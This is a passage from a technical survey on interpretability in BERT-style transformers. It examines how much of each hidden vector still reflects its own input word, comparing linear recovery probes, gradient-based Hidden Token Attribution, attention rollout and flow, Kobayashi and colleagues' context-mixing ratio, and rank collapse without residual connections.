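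Another experiment in the appendix of Brunner and colleagues gives a better answer. They trained the same kinds of map to recover a neighbouring token, one to three places to the left or right, from the vector at position $i$. If the maps relied only on position, this should be about as easy as recovering the token at $i$ itself, because if a token is 30th, the next one is 31st. But the maps recovered neighbours far less often, and the rate dropped further with distance and with depth. Lin and Luo's classifiers could read positions almost perfectly in the first three layers, so a lookup by position should have found the neighbours easily there.

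A plausible reason is that a map that recovers only the position must still fill in the word part of its output, and the safest guess is an average word. Take three tokens whose word parts are 4, 0 and −4 and whose position parts are 1, 2 and 3. For the first token, the map returns (0, 1). By either distance, the nearest candidate is the second token, (0, 2), even though the position part was exactly right. Position alone is enough only if differences in position are large enough relative to differences between words in the summed embeddings.

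The neighbour experiment makes it unlikely that position alone explains the 93%, but it doesn't show how much position helped, especially with repeated words.

### Recovery from the whole vocabulary

*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a test that avoids both problems. BERT's output layer uses the last hidden vectors to predict words from the whole vocabulary, and it doesn't predict positions. The researchers applied this layer unchanged to the vectors of every other layer, which it had never received in training. On film-review sentences with no words masked, it predicted the right token more than 80% of the time in the intermediate layers of most models tested.

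For one sentence about "a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", the decoded text matched the input exactly at layers 8 and 9. At layer 12, "bittersweet" had become "sadseet", with a word of similar meaning replacing one piece of the original. The larger, 24-layer BERT did much worse, especially in its lower layers. Kao and colleagues conclude that residual connections and layer normalisation can't guarantee recovery, since both sizes of BERT have them.

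This is stronger evidence than the 93% that the word itself survives, even though the percentage is lower. Nobody trained a new map for the purpose, so the result can't come from what such a map has learned, a concern Kao and colleagues raise about trained probes in general. But the output layer was trained to predict words from context, so it may have predicted some of the correct words that way instead of recovering them from the vector.

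Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, also recover text without a trained map. They start from a text's hidden vectors and adjust a candidate input step by step until it produces matching vectors. In language models including BERT and GPT-2, they recovered texts even after adding noise to the vectors, counting a text as recovered if fewer than 30% of its tokens were wrong. But the method uses the vectors of the whole text together, so it can succeed even if the information about a word has moved to another position. Its success is therefore only weak evidence that each position still represents its own word.

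### Identity that comes back from context

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tracked word identity through the layers without using position as a target. They trained six-layer transformers on the same data for different tasks, including filling in masked words, as BERT does. In one test, for each of 100 words, they collected 1,000 occurrences, added 9,000 occurrences of the words most easily confused with it (such as "are" and "was" for "is"), and checked whether the nearest vectors belonged to the same word. They also directly estimated how much information a hidden vector carries about its input token.

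In the model trained on masked words, both measures showed the same pattern, with information about the token falling through the lower layers and rising again in the top two. A vector cannot regain lost information about its word from itself, so Voita and colleagues infer that the recovered information came from other tokens in the context. Brunner and colleagues saw no such recovery in BERT, where the rates decline with depth, but they tested a much larger model with fewer candidates.

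The training task explains why identity would return. BERT has to predict the original word at each selected position from the last-layer vector there, and in a tenth of these cases the word is left unchanged in the input. Training therefore favours last-layer vectors from which the original word can be recovered. In models trained to predict the next word, Voita and colleagues found that information about the current token kept declining towards the last layer.

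Correctly recovering the input word from a high-layer vector may therefore depend partly on information from neighbouring tokens. Brunner and colleagues concluded that most hidden vectors can be associated with their input tokens, even when interpreting attention weights, but they doubted that this justified treating a vector as its word. They developed Hidden Token Attribution, which uses gradients to measure how much the input word still contributes to the vector.

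## 2019 to 2021: measuring the mixing with gradients

Brunner and colleagues' Hidden Token Attribution (HTA) estimates each input token's share of a chosen hidden vector. Like saliency, it uses gradients, but it takes the gradient of a vector inside the model instead of the model's output. By this measure, a typical word contributes only about a tenth of the vector at its own position after BERT's last layer, although a linear map can recover 93% of the words from those vectors.

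### From a gradient to a share

Near a given text, a hidden vector is approximately a linear function of the input embeddings. Let $X$ stand for all the embeddings of the text, $f(X)$ for the hidden vector and $\Delta X$ for a small change to the embeddings. Then

$$f(X+\Delta X)\approx f(X)+\nabla_X f(X)^{\top}\Delta X .$$

The gradient $\nabla_X f$ has one block for each token. For the hidden vector $h_j^{l}$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, the block that belongs to the input embedding $e_i$ is

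$$\nabla_{i,j}^{l}=\frac{\partial h_j^{l}}{\partial e_i}.$$

In the smaller BERT both vectors have 768 numbers, so this block is a table of 768 by 768 derivatives, one for each pair of numbers. HTA reduces the table to its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and then divides by the sum of the norms for all tokens:

$$c_{i,j}^{l}=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{i,j}^{l}\rVert}{\sum_{k}\lVert\nabla_{k,j}^{l}\rVert}.$$

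Suppose a text has three tokens and its vectors have two numbers each, with these derivatives for one hidden vector:

$$\nabla_A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla_C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The norms are 5, 3 and 2, so HTA gives token A 50% of the vector, token B 30% and token C 20%.

Brunner and colleagues used the norm, which ignores signs, because they wanted the absolute size of each contribution. They say that multiplying the gradient by the embedding would be the natural way to find out whether a word counted for or against a decision. Since HTA does not require a decision or a task, they could apply it to the same pretrained BERT whose attention maps others had drawn.

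The gradient covers everything between the embedding and the hidden vector, including the residual connections and the feed-forward layers. It also includes a token's effect on the attention weights of other tokens, which the exact split of the attention block leaves out.

These gradient measurements take a lot of computation. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes* that a full table of derivatives takes one backward pass through the network for every number in the hidden vector. For a single hidden vector in the smaller BERT, that means 768 passes. Their method for large language models takes one pass because it measures only how far a token can move the last hidden vector in one chosen direction. Modarressi and colleagues, who multiplied the HTA gradients by the inputs, ran the method on only 256 examples because it required so much computation.

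### How much of its own vector a word supplies

Brunner and colleagues computed the shares for the MRPC sentence pairs they had used in the recovery experiment.

| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a token in the vector at its own position | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Tokens that are not the largest contributor to their own position | 0% | 18% | 30% |

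The median share falls at every layer. In the first three layers, every token is still the largest single contributor to its own position. The 30% in the last column also applies to layer 11.

Brunner and colleagues say strong mixing starts at layer 3, after which some tokens are no longer the largest contributors to their own vectors and the original tokens start to become harder to recover. But the median token's contribution to its own vector falls most in layer 1, from all of it to less than a third. If HTA is right, an attention map for layer 2 already connects positions whose vectors come mostly from other tokens.

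At the median, a token contributes 10.7% to its own position, nearly seven times as much as the average other token does. An average text has 58 tokens, so the other 57 share the remaining 89.3%, or about 1.6% each.

The loss varies by type of word. After layer 1, most types have a median share below 35%, while [CLS] keeps over 40%. From layer 4 on, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs tend to keep more of their own vectors than determiners, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions do. So at the same depth, it is safer to treat a position as representing its own word for a noun like "strategy" than for a determiner like "the".

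The percentages also depend on the length of the text, because every added token adds a term to the denominator. If a token's own norm is 5 and every other token has a norm of 1, the token's share is 33% among ten others and 8% among 57 others. The shares were slightly larger on CoLA, which averages 11 tokens per text, than on MRPC, and Brunner and colleagues attribute the difference to length. Length doesn't so easily explain why slightly more tokens on CoLA had a smaller share than some other token, since a shorter text has fewer other tokens. The results on MNLI were very similar to those on MRPC.

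### Where the context comes from

Close neighbours contribute more context to a token's vector than distant tokens do. Brunner and colleagues grouped the other tokens by distance and found that the contribution of immediate neighbours peaked in the early layers, while that of tokens more than ten places away peaked in the deep layers. Even at the last layer, the closest neighbours remained the largest contributors.

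Their plot by distance sums contributions over all tokens, which may slightly favour short distances. A text of 58 tokens has 57 pairs of adjacent positions but only 28 pairs that are 30 places apart. The summing can't fully explain why nearby tokens tend to contribute most, because Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, found the same pattern in maps of individual texts, which don't sum contributions this way. Self-attention can reach any position equally easily, so BERT must have learned this preference for nearby tokens in training.

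Locality makes attention maps somewhat less misleading. If a position with a high attention weight contains much information from other words, many of those words were probably nearby, so the weight still points to roughly the right part of the sentence.

The important exception is [CLS], the position whose vector feeds the classifier. Its context comes mainly from around the first [SEP], which separates the two sentences, and the tokens directly before and after it contribute the most. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training to judge whether one sentence follows another. They measured a model without fine-tuning, and training on a different task could well change where [CLS] gets its content.

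They also traced single words through the sentence pair about a pie business. "He" took most of its context from the verb "said", and "strategy" from "growth", the word before it. In the first layers, "fit" took context from its neighbours, and towards the last layers it took context from its object, "strategy", and from the other "fit" in the second sentence. An attention map can suggest similar links, but HTA traces them to the input words.

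### Strong mixing and high recovery

At the last layer, 30% of tokens contribute less to their own vector than some other token does, but the linear map fails to recover the original token in only 7% of cases. The map therefore recovers at least 23% of all tokens from vectors to which another token contributes more. At every layer, Brunner and colleagues found more tokens that contributed less than another token to their own vector than tokens the map failed to recover.

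The two results are compatible because recovery compares the candidates with one another, whereas a share compares one token with all the others together. Suppose the shares at the last layer were the lengths of vectors at right angles to each other. The word itself supplies a vector of length 0.107, and each of the 57 other tokens supplies one of length 0.0157. Since these 57 vectors point in different directions, their sum has a length of only

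$$\sqrt{57}\times 0.0157\approx 0.118 .$$

The mixture then has a cosine of 0.67 with the word's own part and only 0.10 with the part from any other token, so a lookup by angle would easily pick the right word. This is only an illustration, because HTA's shares come from gradients and are not really lengths of parts. But it also shows that the size of the context's contribution depends heavily on how the parts are added. The context has 89% of the total when the lengths are summed token by token, but its parts add up to a vector hardly longer than the word's own part.

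Tokens outweighed by a single other word can still be recovered, probably because a word reaches its own position along the residual connections but reaches other positions only through the matrices of the attention heads. The same word would then be represented differently at its own position than elsewhere, and a learned map could pick out the directions in which a position's own word appears.

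Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) provide some support for this in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*. They followed gradients along individual routes from an input word to the prediction. For each word, they searched for one position per layer to keep the influence on the prediction high, then chose either an attention head or the residual connection for each step. Residual connections made up 75.4% of the chosen steps. In sentences where BERT had to choose between "is" and "are", the influence of the subject, "farmer" or "farmers", stayed at the subject's own position until an attention head in the last layer passed it on.

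The search keeps only one strong route per word, so the 75.4% is not a share of all influence. The many weaker routes through other positions can add up to heavy mixing, which HTA measures. A word can therefore have one strong route along its own position and still supply only a small part of the vector there.

Brunner and colleagues similarly suggested that a token can gather context and still "retain the essence of the original input word", but they left open which directions of the vector hold this essence. This matters for attribution because an attention head reduces the 768 numbers of each vector to 64. Depending on its matrices, the head could pass on mainly the word or mainly the context. The word's share of the whole vector doesn't show which, so Pascual and colleagues applied HTA to the outputs of individual heads.

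### One head, two starting points

They used 1,800 examples from MNLI, with 63,456 tokens in all and a median length of 34 tokens. They limited the texts to 64 tokens because in longer texts a BERT head's output no longer determines its attention weights.

For each of the 144 heads, Pascual and colleagues computed HTA twice, once using the gradient of the head's output with respect to its direct inputs (the hidden vectors from the layer below) and once using the gradient with respect to the model's input embeddings. They compared each set of shares with the attention weights, position by position, and averaged the correlations for each head. Pearson correlation compares the values themselves, while Spearman correlation compares only their order.

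| Compared with attention weights | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HTA from the head's direct inputs | Above 0.85 for 90% of heads, above 0.7 for all but two | Above 0.95 for 75% of heads, below 0.9 for only four |
| HTA from the model's input | Below 0.5 for most heads after four layers; median below 0.25 in the last four layers | Median below 0.7 at layer 3 and below 0.25 at the last layer |

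Attention weights match attribution to the vectors that enter the head, but in deep layers they are a poor guide to the model's input words. Pascual and colleagues call attribution to the head's inputs the local view and attribution to the model's inputs the global view.

They took the high local correlations as validation of HTA, since attention is the only operation inside a head. But the agreement largely follows from how a head computes its output. Without constant terms, the output at position $i$ is $o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{i,j}\,x_jW_V$. With the attention weights held fixed, the derivative of $o_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is $\alpha_{i,j}$ times a matrix that is the same for every $j$, so its norm is $\alpha_{i,j}\lVert W_V\rVert$. Dividing by the sum over all positions cancels $\lVert W_V\rVert$ and leaves the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention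 Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) uses the same derivative to explain why attention and gradients agree.

The real gradient differs from the attention weight only because changing $x_j$ also changes the weights. The high correlations therefore mean that this effect rarely makes the two measures differ much. We can't infer from them whether either one measures how much a position contributes.

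Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, object that gradients, like attention weights, ignore the size of the input. The omission is modest for most words in BERT, because the lengths of the transformed vectors typically lie within about 22% of the average for the head. It is serious for [SEP], where attention weight and vector length have a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words. The [SEP] positions with the largest weights therefore tend to supply the shortest vectors.

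The fall in correlation with depth is better evidence than the local agreement, because the method, the heads and the texts stay the same and only the starting point changes. Mixing in the layers below is enough to produce such a fall. In the three-token example from the first section, the shares that position A drew from the three positions correlate at −0.51 with the shares that the three words contributed. In BERT, some of the fall may come from the gradient itself, which approximates more non-linear steps as the distance grows. But the fall starts within a few layers and continues to the top, and it is consistent with the falling shares that Brunner and colleagues measured.

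Adding up attention over many heads and positions restores some of the agreement with the input. Maiorca and colleagues did this for 85 documents in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small decoder model, and compared the total attention each token receives with its total effect on the model's predictions, measured by gradients. The rank correlation averaged 0.635 when they weighted attention by the length of what each head writes, and 0.534 when they didn't. This test is coarser because it concerns which tokens matter to the text as a whole, whereas Pascual and colleagues compared which tokens reach one position through one head. Gradient scores from models without attention, such as Mamba, agreed with the transformers' attention about as well, so part of the correlation may just reflect which words are important in a given text.

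### What happened to the patterns

Pascual and colleagues first plotted the attention weights by relative position. Heads in the early layers attend mostly to earlier positions, and three heads in layer 2 give almost no weight to later positions. In the deeper layers, most heads attend mainly to later positions. German and Arabic versions of BERT showed the same trend.

When they plotted HTA from the model's input instead, the difference between past and future largely disappeared, especially after layer 4. By then the vectors already contain much of the text that precedes them. If a head in layer 10 attends from position 20 to position 25, it may draw on earlier words as well as later ones, because the vector at position 25 can contain much of what stood at positions 15 to 24. Pascual and colleagues compare the attention trend to the way people read, from left to right. Their own attribution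 results are evidence against applying that comparison to words, because the deep heads draw on earlier and later words more evenly than their attention suggests.

They then compared individual maps, using the five shapes that Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues had found in BERT's attention in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019). Some maps have vertical stripes at special tokens, and others have blocks within each sentence. In diagonal maps, each position attends to the previous or next one. A fourth type combines vertical and diagonal lines. Heterogeneous maps vary widely and fit none of the other shapes.

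The vertical and diagonal lines fade in the attribution maps. Heads with these attention patterns look like the heterogeneous ones, with somewhat larger contributions near the diagonal. The diagonal lines fade because a head that attends only to the next position collects whatever that position has gathered from the rest of the text. Sun and Marasović had found more diagonal maps with effective attention than with raw attention, but effective attention doesn't correct for this mixing in the layers below.

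Pascual and colleagues concluded that BERT stores general context at the [SEP] positions and that vertical heads retrieve it from there. This seems to conflict with the view that attending to [SEP] is a way of doing nothing, but both accounts can be true. The transformed vectors at [SEP] are short, so the vector at [SEP] may contain general context of which the heads pass on very little. HTA can't be used to decide between the accounts, because its shares add up to 1 however little a head delivers. If one head delivers a vector of length 10 and another a vector of length 0.1, both with half their gradient from the same word, HTA gives that word 50% in each case.

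The block pattern survives in the attribution maps only up to layer 4. In those layers, positions have gathered context mainly from their own sentence, so attending to a sentence's positions still brings in that sentence's words. Mixing within a group of tokens doesn't harm attribution to the group as a whole, so an attention map from these layers can correctly show which sentence a head draws on, even where it would be wrong about the word.

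### Sensitivity is not information

Pascual and colleagues describe HTA as measuring how much information from each input token a hidden vector contains. But a gradient measures only how strongly the vector responds to very small changes around the token's actual embedding, so it can be too low or too high as a measure of information.

The gradient is too low where a function has flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ does, then stays at 1 as $x$ increases further. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a smoother case, in which an input changes the output by 0.993 but the gradient at the end is only 0.034. The input there is 1, so multiplying the gradient by it still gives 0.034.

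The softmax in each attention head flattens out in the same way. The derivative of an attention weight $\alpha$ with respect to its own score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. When nearly all of a head's weight is on one word, a small change to that word barely changes the weight, so the word seems to have almost no effect on where the head attends. HTA still measures the word's contribution through its value vector, but it can miss the word's role in directing attention.

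A gradient overstates how much information an output carries about a word when the function is steep but has few possible results. A steep switch with outputs between 0 and 1 can have a gradient of 25 at its midpoint, but if it only separates plural nouns from singular ones, its output carries at most one bit about the word. The gradient can also understate the information because it depends on scale. If a hidden vector contains an exact copy of one word's embedding, scaled down to a hundredth of its size, the gradient for that word is small even though the vector still contains all the information about it.

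HTA's percentages are therefore best read as shares of sensitivity. Pascual and colleagues validated HTA against attention weights, but a direct check would be to replace a word and measure how far the hidden vectors move. Another remedy for flat regions is to average the gradient over a path from a neutral input to the actual one. Lu and colleagues did this, starting from the embedding of BERT's placeholder for masked words. With HTA, averaging over 50 points would raise the number of backward passes for a single hidden vector from 768 to 38,400.

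## 2020 to 2021: following attention through the layers and weighing the residual connection

A model computes all its attention weights in a single forward pass, whereas HTA needs hundreds of backward passes for one hidden vector. In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two ways to combine the weights of all layers into scores for the input words. Both depend on a guess about how much of each vector arrives through the residual connection. A year later, Kobayashi and colleagues measured this amount in BERT and found that it was far larger than the guess.

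### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema represent the model as a graph. Every position at every layer is a node, with the input tokens as the bottom row, and edges link each node to all nodes one layer down. Each edge's weight is the attention weight between its two positions, averaged over the layer's heads.

To include the residual connections, they simplify the layer. Let $W$ be the table of averaged attention weights, with one row per position, and let $V$ hold the positions' vectors. If the heads passed these vectors on unchanged, a layer with a residual connection would compute

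$$V+WV=(W+I)\,V ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every row of $W+I$ adds up to 2, so they halve it:

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I .$$

The halving makes each row sum to 1 again. It also fixes the residual connection's share at 50% for every position in every layer of every model.

Rollout treats the edge weights as proportions and multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers, which adds up every route from a position down to an input word:

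$$R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)} .$$

Row $i$ of $R$ holds the scores of all input words for position $i$, and the scores add up to 1. To score the input words for a single head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's weights by the rollout of the layers below it. They still average over the heads in those lower layers, because the feed-forward layers there have already mixed the heads' outputs.

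Flow treats the same weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the position without exceeding the capacity of any edge. In the three-token example from the first section, the narrowest edges on position A's three routes to token B are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so the flow is 0.9. Token A gets 0.4 and token C gets 0.5. Rollout gave A 0.21, B 0.53 and C 0.26. Both methods rank B first, C second and A last, but the flow scores don't add up to 1, because each is computed as if the whole network were available to a single token.

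With more layers, different routes share edges, so adding up each route's narrowest edge no longer works. If two routes could each carry 0.4 but both pass through an edge with a capacity of 0.5, together they carry 0.5. Flow therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm, which makes it slow. According to Abnar and Zuidema, for $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, rollout takes on the order of $Ln^2$ steps and flow takes on the order of $L^2n^4$. With 12 layers and 100 tokens, that is 120,000 steps for rollout and 14.4 billion for flow.

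### Verbs and film reviews

They tested both methods on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should use "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model had six layers with eight heads each, attended in both directions, and predicted the verb's number from an added [CLS] token with 96% accuracy.

Abnar and Zuidema ranked the words without using attention, by a method they call blank-out. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between blank-out and the scores for [CLS] over 2,000 sentences.

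| Scores for [CLS] | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does, as expected if the earlier layers have mixed the words. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still represents one word, already reaches an agreement of 0.69. On this task, following attention through all six layers improves agreement very little over using first-layer attention alone.

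Rollout's low correlation in layer 1 comes from [CLS]. In that layer, rollout halves every attention weight and then adds 0.5 to the score of [CLS]. This moves [CLS] to the top of the ranking and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. After six layers, the residual connections alone contribute only 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%, to the score of [CLS]. Rollout therefore probably improves with depth partly because this contribution shrinks.

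Rollout and flow had a smaller advantage over raw attention at the last layer when all three were compared with input gradients instead of blank-out scores. The correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema consider flow more reliable than rollout. They suggest that rollout's strict proportions don't add accuracy when there are so many simplifying assumptions.

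In one example sentence, which the model classified correctly, both methods gave high scores to the subject "article" and the distracting plural "systems". Changing "article" to "articles" flipped the model's answer. Neither method can show that one word counted for the answer and the other against it, since all the scores are positive.

The results were much weaker on a pretrained model. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The correlation for first-layer raw attention was 0.12. These are averages over only 100 reviews, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so each average is uncertain by about 0.02. The differences between the methods are hardly larger than that, and all three correlate only weakly with the gradients. Modarressi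 and colleagues tested rollout again in 2022 when they introduced GlobEnc.

Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour the first tokens of the text in decoder models. The first position in these models attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there in all the layers below. If a text has two tokens and the second position divides its attention equally between them, then with the residual connection it keeps 75% per layer and passes 25% to the first. After 12 layers, rollout assigns 0.75<sup>12</sup>, or 3%, to the second token and 97% to the first. They propose normalising the scores by how many positions can attend to each token.

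### One vector per input position

Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the assumed 50% with a measurement. The first section mentioned that the attention block's output splits exactly into one vector per input position plus a constant, as long as the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation stay fixed. For position $i$, the split starts with the sum that enters layer normalisation. Let $y_j$ be the part of this sum that comes from position $j$:

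$$y_j=\sum_h\alpha^h_{i,j}f^h(x_j)\quad\text{for } j\neq i,\qquad y_i=\sum_h\alpha^h_{i,i}f^h(x_i)+x_i .$$

The position's own part includes both its attention to itself and the old vector $x_i$ from the residual connection. The whole sum is $y=\sum_j y_j$, and layer normalisation splits along with it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\frac{\sum_j y_j-\sum_j m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma+\beta=\sum_j g(y_j)+\beta,\qquad g(y_j)=\frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma .$$

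All parts share the divisor $s(y)$. The constant $\beta$ belongs to no position, so Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out of the comparison.

Suppose a position's own part is (5, 1, 2, 0) and the other positions together supply (0, 0, 3, 1). The sum is (5, 1, 5, 1), with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, layer normalisation turns it into (1, −1, 1, −1). The same result can be computed in two parts, by subtracting each part's own mean and dividing by the sum's standard deviation of 2. The own part has a mean of 2 and becomes (1.5, −0.5, 0, −1), and the context part has a mean of 1 and becomes (−0.5, −0.5, 1, 0). These two vectors add up to (1, −1, 1, −1), so the split is exact.

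The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

$$r_i=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_{j\neq i}g(y_j)\big\rVert}{\big\lVert\sum_{j\neq i}g(y_j)\big\rVert+\lVert g(y_i)\rVert} .$$

In the example, the context part has a length of 1.22 and the own part a length of 1.87, so the ratio is 40%. The formula adds the context vectors before measuring their length, so if two other positions supply opposite vectors, they cancel and don't count as mixing.

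### How little one layer mixes

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio for every token in every layer of BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. They compared five ways of calculating it, each accounting for a different part of the attention block.

| What the calculation includes | Mean share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 85.2% |
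| Attention weights, with the residual connection at 50% as in rollout | 48.6% |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors and of the residual connection's vector | 22.3% |
| The whole attention block, with layer normalisation | 18.8% |

The attention weights suggest that nearly everything in a position's new vector comes from other positions. Rollout's assumption halves that share, so it can never exceed 50%. When the calculation includes the whole block, the share averages less than a fifth, although it ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% for single tokens.

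The result varies little between models of the same size. The mean was 17.5% for 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and 16.2% for RoBERTa-base, a model of the same size with a different training recipe. For BERT-base on three other datasets, it was between 18% and 19%. The result does depend on the number of layers. The mean was 14.9% for BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and 37.3% for a tiny version of BERT with two, which has to gather its context in fewer steps.

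If attention and the residual connection supplied vectors of similar length, the ratio would be near 50%. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to the matrices in the heads. They estimate from these matrices that the heads shrink a random vector to 0.88 times its length on average in BERT-base and 0.80 times in BERT-large, but stretch it to 1.86 times in the tiny version. Heads also place much of their attention weight on positions with short transformed vectors, such as [SEP], which add little to the output. Layer normalisation then multiplies the vector by learned weights that favour the residual part, which accounts for the drop from 22.3% to 18.8%.

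The first of these explanations doesn't fit every model. In RoBERTa-base the matrices stretch a random vector to 1.30 times its length, yet the model's ratio is lower than BERT-base's. Averaging may partly explain the lower ratio, since an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors are.

The mixing ratio is higher in the early layers of BERT-base than in the later ones. In the middle and deep layers it is 15% to 20% overall, but 19% to 30% at the placeholders for masked words, where the model has to rely on context. Common words also take in more context than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's place in the frequency list, where "the" is first, and its mixing ratio is −0.54. This agrees with Brunner and colleagues' finding that nouns keep more of their own vectors than determiners. In the smaller versions of BERT, however, Kobayashi and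 colleagues found either no such pattern or the opposite one.

In BERT-base, mixing for [CLS] is strongest in one of the last two layers. Averaging over all tokens therefore overstates how well [CLS] preserves its content in the layers nearest the classifier.

### Twelve layers of small steps

Over 12 layers, the choice between 48.6% and 18.8% matters enormously. Consider the direct path, by which a word's contribution stays at its own position in every layer. On average, it keeps 51.4% per layer under rollout's assumption and 81.2% with the measured ratio:

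$$0.514^{12}\approx 0.0003,\qquad 0.812^{12}\approx 0.08 .$$

The direct path thus keeps about 0.03% in one case and about 8% in the other, some 240 times as much.

A word can also contribute to its own final vector indirectly, through other positions that have drawn on it. If every position in a text of 122 tokens drew equally on all the others, the word would supply a total of 0.9% of its own final vector under rollout's assumption, barely more than the average token's 1/122, or 0.8%. With the measured ratio, it would supply 8.8%, more than ten times the average.

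The 8% is close to HTA's 10.7% for the last layer, but the two methods disagree sharply in earlier layers, so this doesn't confirm either figure. After the first layer, HTA attributes only 30.6% of the median word's vector to the word itself, while the direct path would keep about 81%. After six layers, the shares are 14.4% for HTA and about 29% for the direct path. Stronger mixing in the early layers can't explain the first-layer gap, because even the highest mixing ratio that Kobayashi and colleagues found for any token in BERT-base on the Wikipedia data, 61.3%, would leave 38.7%. HTA's shares also fall as texts get longer, while the direct path's do not, so the last-layer figures would not be close on texts of another length.

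A more basic problem is that the length of a vector doesn't measure its share of the information. If two vectors are at right angles, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of their sum, so squared length would be at least as natural a choice. With lengths of 0.812 for the token's own part and 0.188 for the rest, the token's own part has 95% of the squared length. Over 12 layers, the direct path would then keep 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or a little over half, instead of 8%, from the same measurements. A short vector may also carry something decisive, such as whether a noun is plural. The 8% helps show how much rollout's assumption matters, but it doesn't measure how much of the word is left.

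The calculation also covers only the attention blocks. Kobayashi and colleagues left the feed-forward layers, with their own residual connections and normalisation, for later work.

### Without residual connections, all positions converge

The residual connection also keeps the positions of a text distinct. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, stacking attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward layers makes the vectors at all positions converge to a single vector. They call this rank collapse, since a table of vectors with identical rows has rank 1. If every position had the same vector, no method could recover a word from the vector at its position.

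Attention averages the values at different positions, which brings them closer together. Suppose two positions have the values 0 and 10, and each gives 70% of its attention to itself and 30% to the other. Their values become 3 and 7 after one layer, and 4.2 and 5.8 after two. If the weights stay fixed, each layer shrinks the gap by the same factor.

In a transformer, the attention weights of different positions also become more alike as their vectors do, which makes the collapse much faster. We can write every vector as a common vector plus a deviation of size $\varepsilon$. A softmax ignores any amount that all the scores in a row share, so the attention weights of two positions differ only because of the products of their queries' deviations with the keys' deviations, which are of size $\varepsilon^2$. The outputs of the two positions differ by these differences in weight times the deviations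 of the vectors being averaged, so the difference is of size $\varepsilon^3$.

Dong and colleagues turn this into a bound for $L$ layers with $H$ heads each. Let $\rho_0$ measure how far the input vectors are from being identical, and $\rho_L$ the same for the output. If $\beta$ limits the size of the weight matrices and $d_k$ is the length of the queries and keys, then

$$\rho_L\le\left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\rho_0^{\,3^L} .$$

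If the factor in brackets is 1 and $\rho_0$ is 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and below one hundred-millionth after three. Halving the distance at each layer would take 26 layers to reach the same value. The bound guarantees convergence only if the weight matrices are small and the vectors start out similar enough, but Dong and colleagues observed convergence well outside those conditions. When they removed the residual connections from BERT and two related models, the vectors at different positions converged rapidly on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, both before and after training. The feed-forward layers didn't prevent this convergence, though in the trained models they received inputs very unlike those they had learned to process.

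With residual connections, the output is a sum over paths, and at each layer a path either passes through one attention head or skips attention. In a model the size of BERT-base, one path skips attention in all 12 layers, and 144 paths pass through only one head in total. That first path carries the input vectors upward unchanged, which keeps them distinct. Dong and colleagues trained small models on three artificial tasks, such as sorting letters, and found that the paths through one head predicted the answers fairly well, while long paths did little better than guessing. The path without attention was useless for these tasks, probably because it carries nothing from other positions.

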